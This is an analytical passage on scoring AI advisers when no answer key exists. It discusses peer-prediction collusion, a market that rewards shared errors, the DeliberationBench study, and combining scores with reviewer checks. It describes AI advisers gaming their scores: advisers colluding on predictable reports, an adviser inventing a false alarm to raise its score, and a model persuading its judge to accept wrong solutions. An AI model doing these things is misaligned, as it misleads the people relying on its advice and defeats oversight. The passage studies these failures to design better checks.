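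The proof assumes that each participant has one private answer to report or distort. It doesn't cover the case where they all report something else they know, such as what the engineer would think. Suppose half of a city's piers are sound, and two advisers independently judge each pier correctly 90% of the time. They can expect to agree on 82% of the piers and earn about 0.22 per pier. Now suppose both instead report what the engineer would conclude from a sensor reading, which they can predict perfectly. If she would call half the piers sound, they will always agree and earn 0.69 per pier, about three times as much. This works only if both advisers do it, which they might if they have similar training.

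Srinivasan and colleagues propose a market in which traders forecast one after another until the market closes at random. It pays everyone except the last few traders according to how much they moved the forecast towards the final one. The last trader has seen all the earlier forecasts, so they should be the best informed. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium if the traders are rational, share the same initial beliefs and have separate evidence, so that one trader's errors don't predict another's. If every trader relies on the same broken sensor, the last condition fails, and the market can reward them all for agreeing on a false answer.

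*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) provides some encouraging evidence from an experiment with human forecasters. It tested reciprocal scoring, which compares forecasters with one another instead of with the outcome. Forecasters scored this way were more accurate than those who weren't scored and slightly less accurate than those scored with a proper scoring rule, though the second difference wasn't statistically significant. Measuring accuracy required questions with known answers, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate forecasters would be on questions whose answers can't be checked.

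### Judging how beliefs were changed

Another approach is to judge how an adviser changes the evaluator's beliefs instead of judging the beliefs themselves. We could ask whether she would endorse the change if she knew more, or whether it resembles the change that careful discussion produces.

Either test could catch behavior that an accuracy score rewards. The false alarm about module 3 improved the security manager's total score, but she would probably object if she learned that the adviser had made it up. She might also accept a well-supported estimate of 80% as good advice even if it turned out to be wrong.

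*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the influence of language models with that of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens give their opinions on some policies, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the policies in small groups, question competing experts and then give their opinions again. The researchers took 65 proposals from four such polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each person one of twelve topics and one of six language models. About three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel.

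On average, the models shifted opinions in the same direction as the polls had. This held for proposals about American politics (p = 0.02) and about AI chatbots (p = 0.01). The association was absent among people who had talked about travel, so it seems to have come from discussing the topic of the proposals.

The two kinds of influence differed in other ways. Opinions became more spread out after conversations with the models, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, though this increase wasn't clearly larger than in the travel group. Deliberation had brought opinions closer together by 0.13. It had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31, while the models left that gap almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this.

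Participants rated some models much higher than others for accuracy and enjoyment, but the models had very similar effects on opinions. This is another reason not to use approval to measure how advice affects people's beliefs.

The comparison is a limited test of an adviser. It uses average opinions, so a model could match the polls while pushing many individuals the wrong way. The proposals are also mostly about what governments and companies should do, so agreeing with the polls doesn't show that anyone's factual beliefs became more accurate.

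*DeliberationBench* also depends on a chosen list of questions. More than half of its 65 proposals are about chatbots. According to its supplement, the researchers preferred recent polls on topics that hadn't changed much, even when other topics were more important, and left out immigration for this reason. Hewitt and colleagues warn against training models to match the polls. A model trained that way could learn the 65 results, and would lose reward for telling people something important that the briefing materials had missed.

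### What counts as fuller information

Someone has to choose the extra information when we ask what the evaluator would endorse on fuller information, even if we don't hold a poll. In a deliberative poll, experts choose the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can do this from a completely neutral position.

Suppose the adviser tells the engineer that the piers passed their last inspection, and her credence that they are sound rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Whether she would endorse that change depends on what else we tell her. The credences in this table are invented for illustration.

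| Information added, in order | Her credence that the piers are sound | Does she endorse the rise to 0.9? |
|---|---|---|
| The piers passed their last inspection | 0.9 | Yes |
| The inspection was twelve years ago | 0.5 | No |
| Similar piers on the river have lasted a century | 0.85 | More or less |
| Bacteria in the mud are corroding the steel piles | 0.3 | No |

Each line is true, and each one changes the verdict. We can't avoid this by giving her all the information there is. She would then know whether the piers were sound and could compare her earlier credence with the truth. That comparison is an accuracy score again, and it needs the answer key we didn't have.

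Still, reviewing omissions has an advantage over asking more questions, because a second engineer can see that the age of the inspection matters without knowing whether the piers are sound. The inspection records may also contain important facts that nobody thought to write a question about. But if nobody has recorded the bacteria, the second engineer is no more likely to think of them than the person who wrote the questions.

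### Combining a score with checks

Defenders of scoring can accept most of this and still object that no alternative provides the guarantee the sceptic wants. A developer who gives up accuracy scores will probably rely on approval instead. Approval favoured flattering chatbots over accurate ones, and it taught a model to persuade its judge to accept wrong solutions.

A developer could score randomly drawn questions and have a second engineer review a sample of messages. The reviewer would see everything the adviser had access to, and would look for claims without evidence and omissions that would change the reader's mind. Scoring can reveal a persuasive mistake that the reviewer misses, because the mistake leads to wrong answers, while the reviewer can catch the selective summary about the piers even if no scored question covers them. Using both should work better than either alone, provided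 the reviewer doesn't share the evaluator's blind spots.

Neither would catch an adviser that knows a sensor is faulty when the records and the answer key both rely on that sensor. If the developer can't rule this out, the engineer should avoid decisions that are safe only if the adviser is right. She could, for example, keep heavy lorries off the bridge until a diver has inspected the piers.
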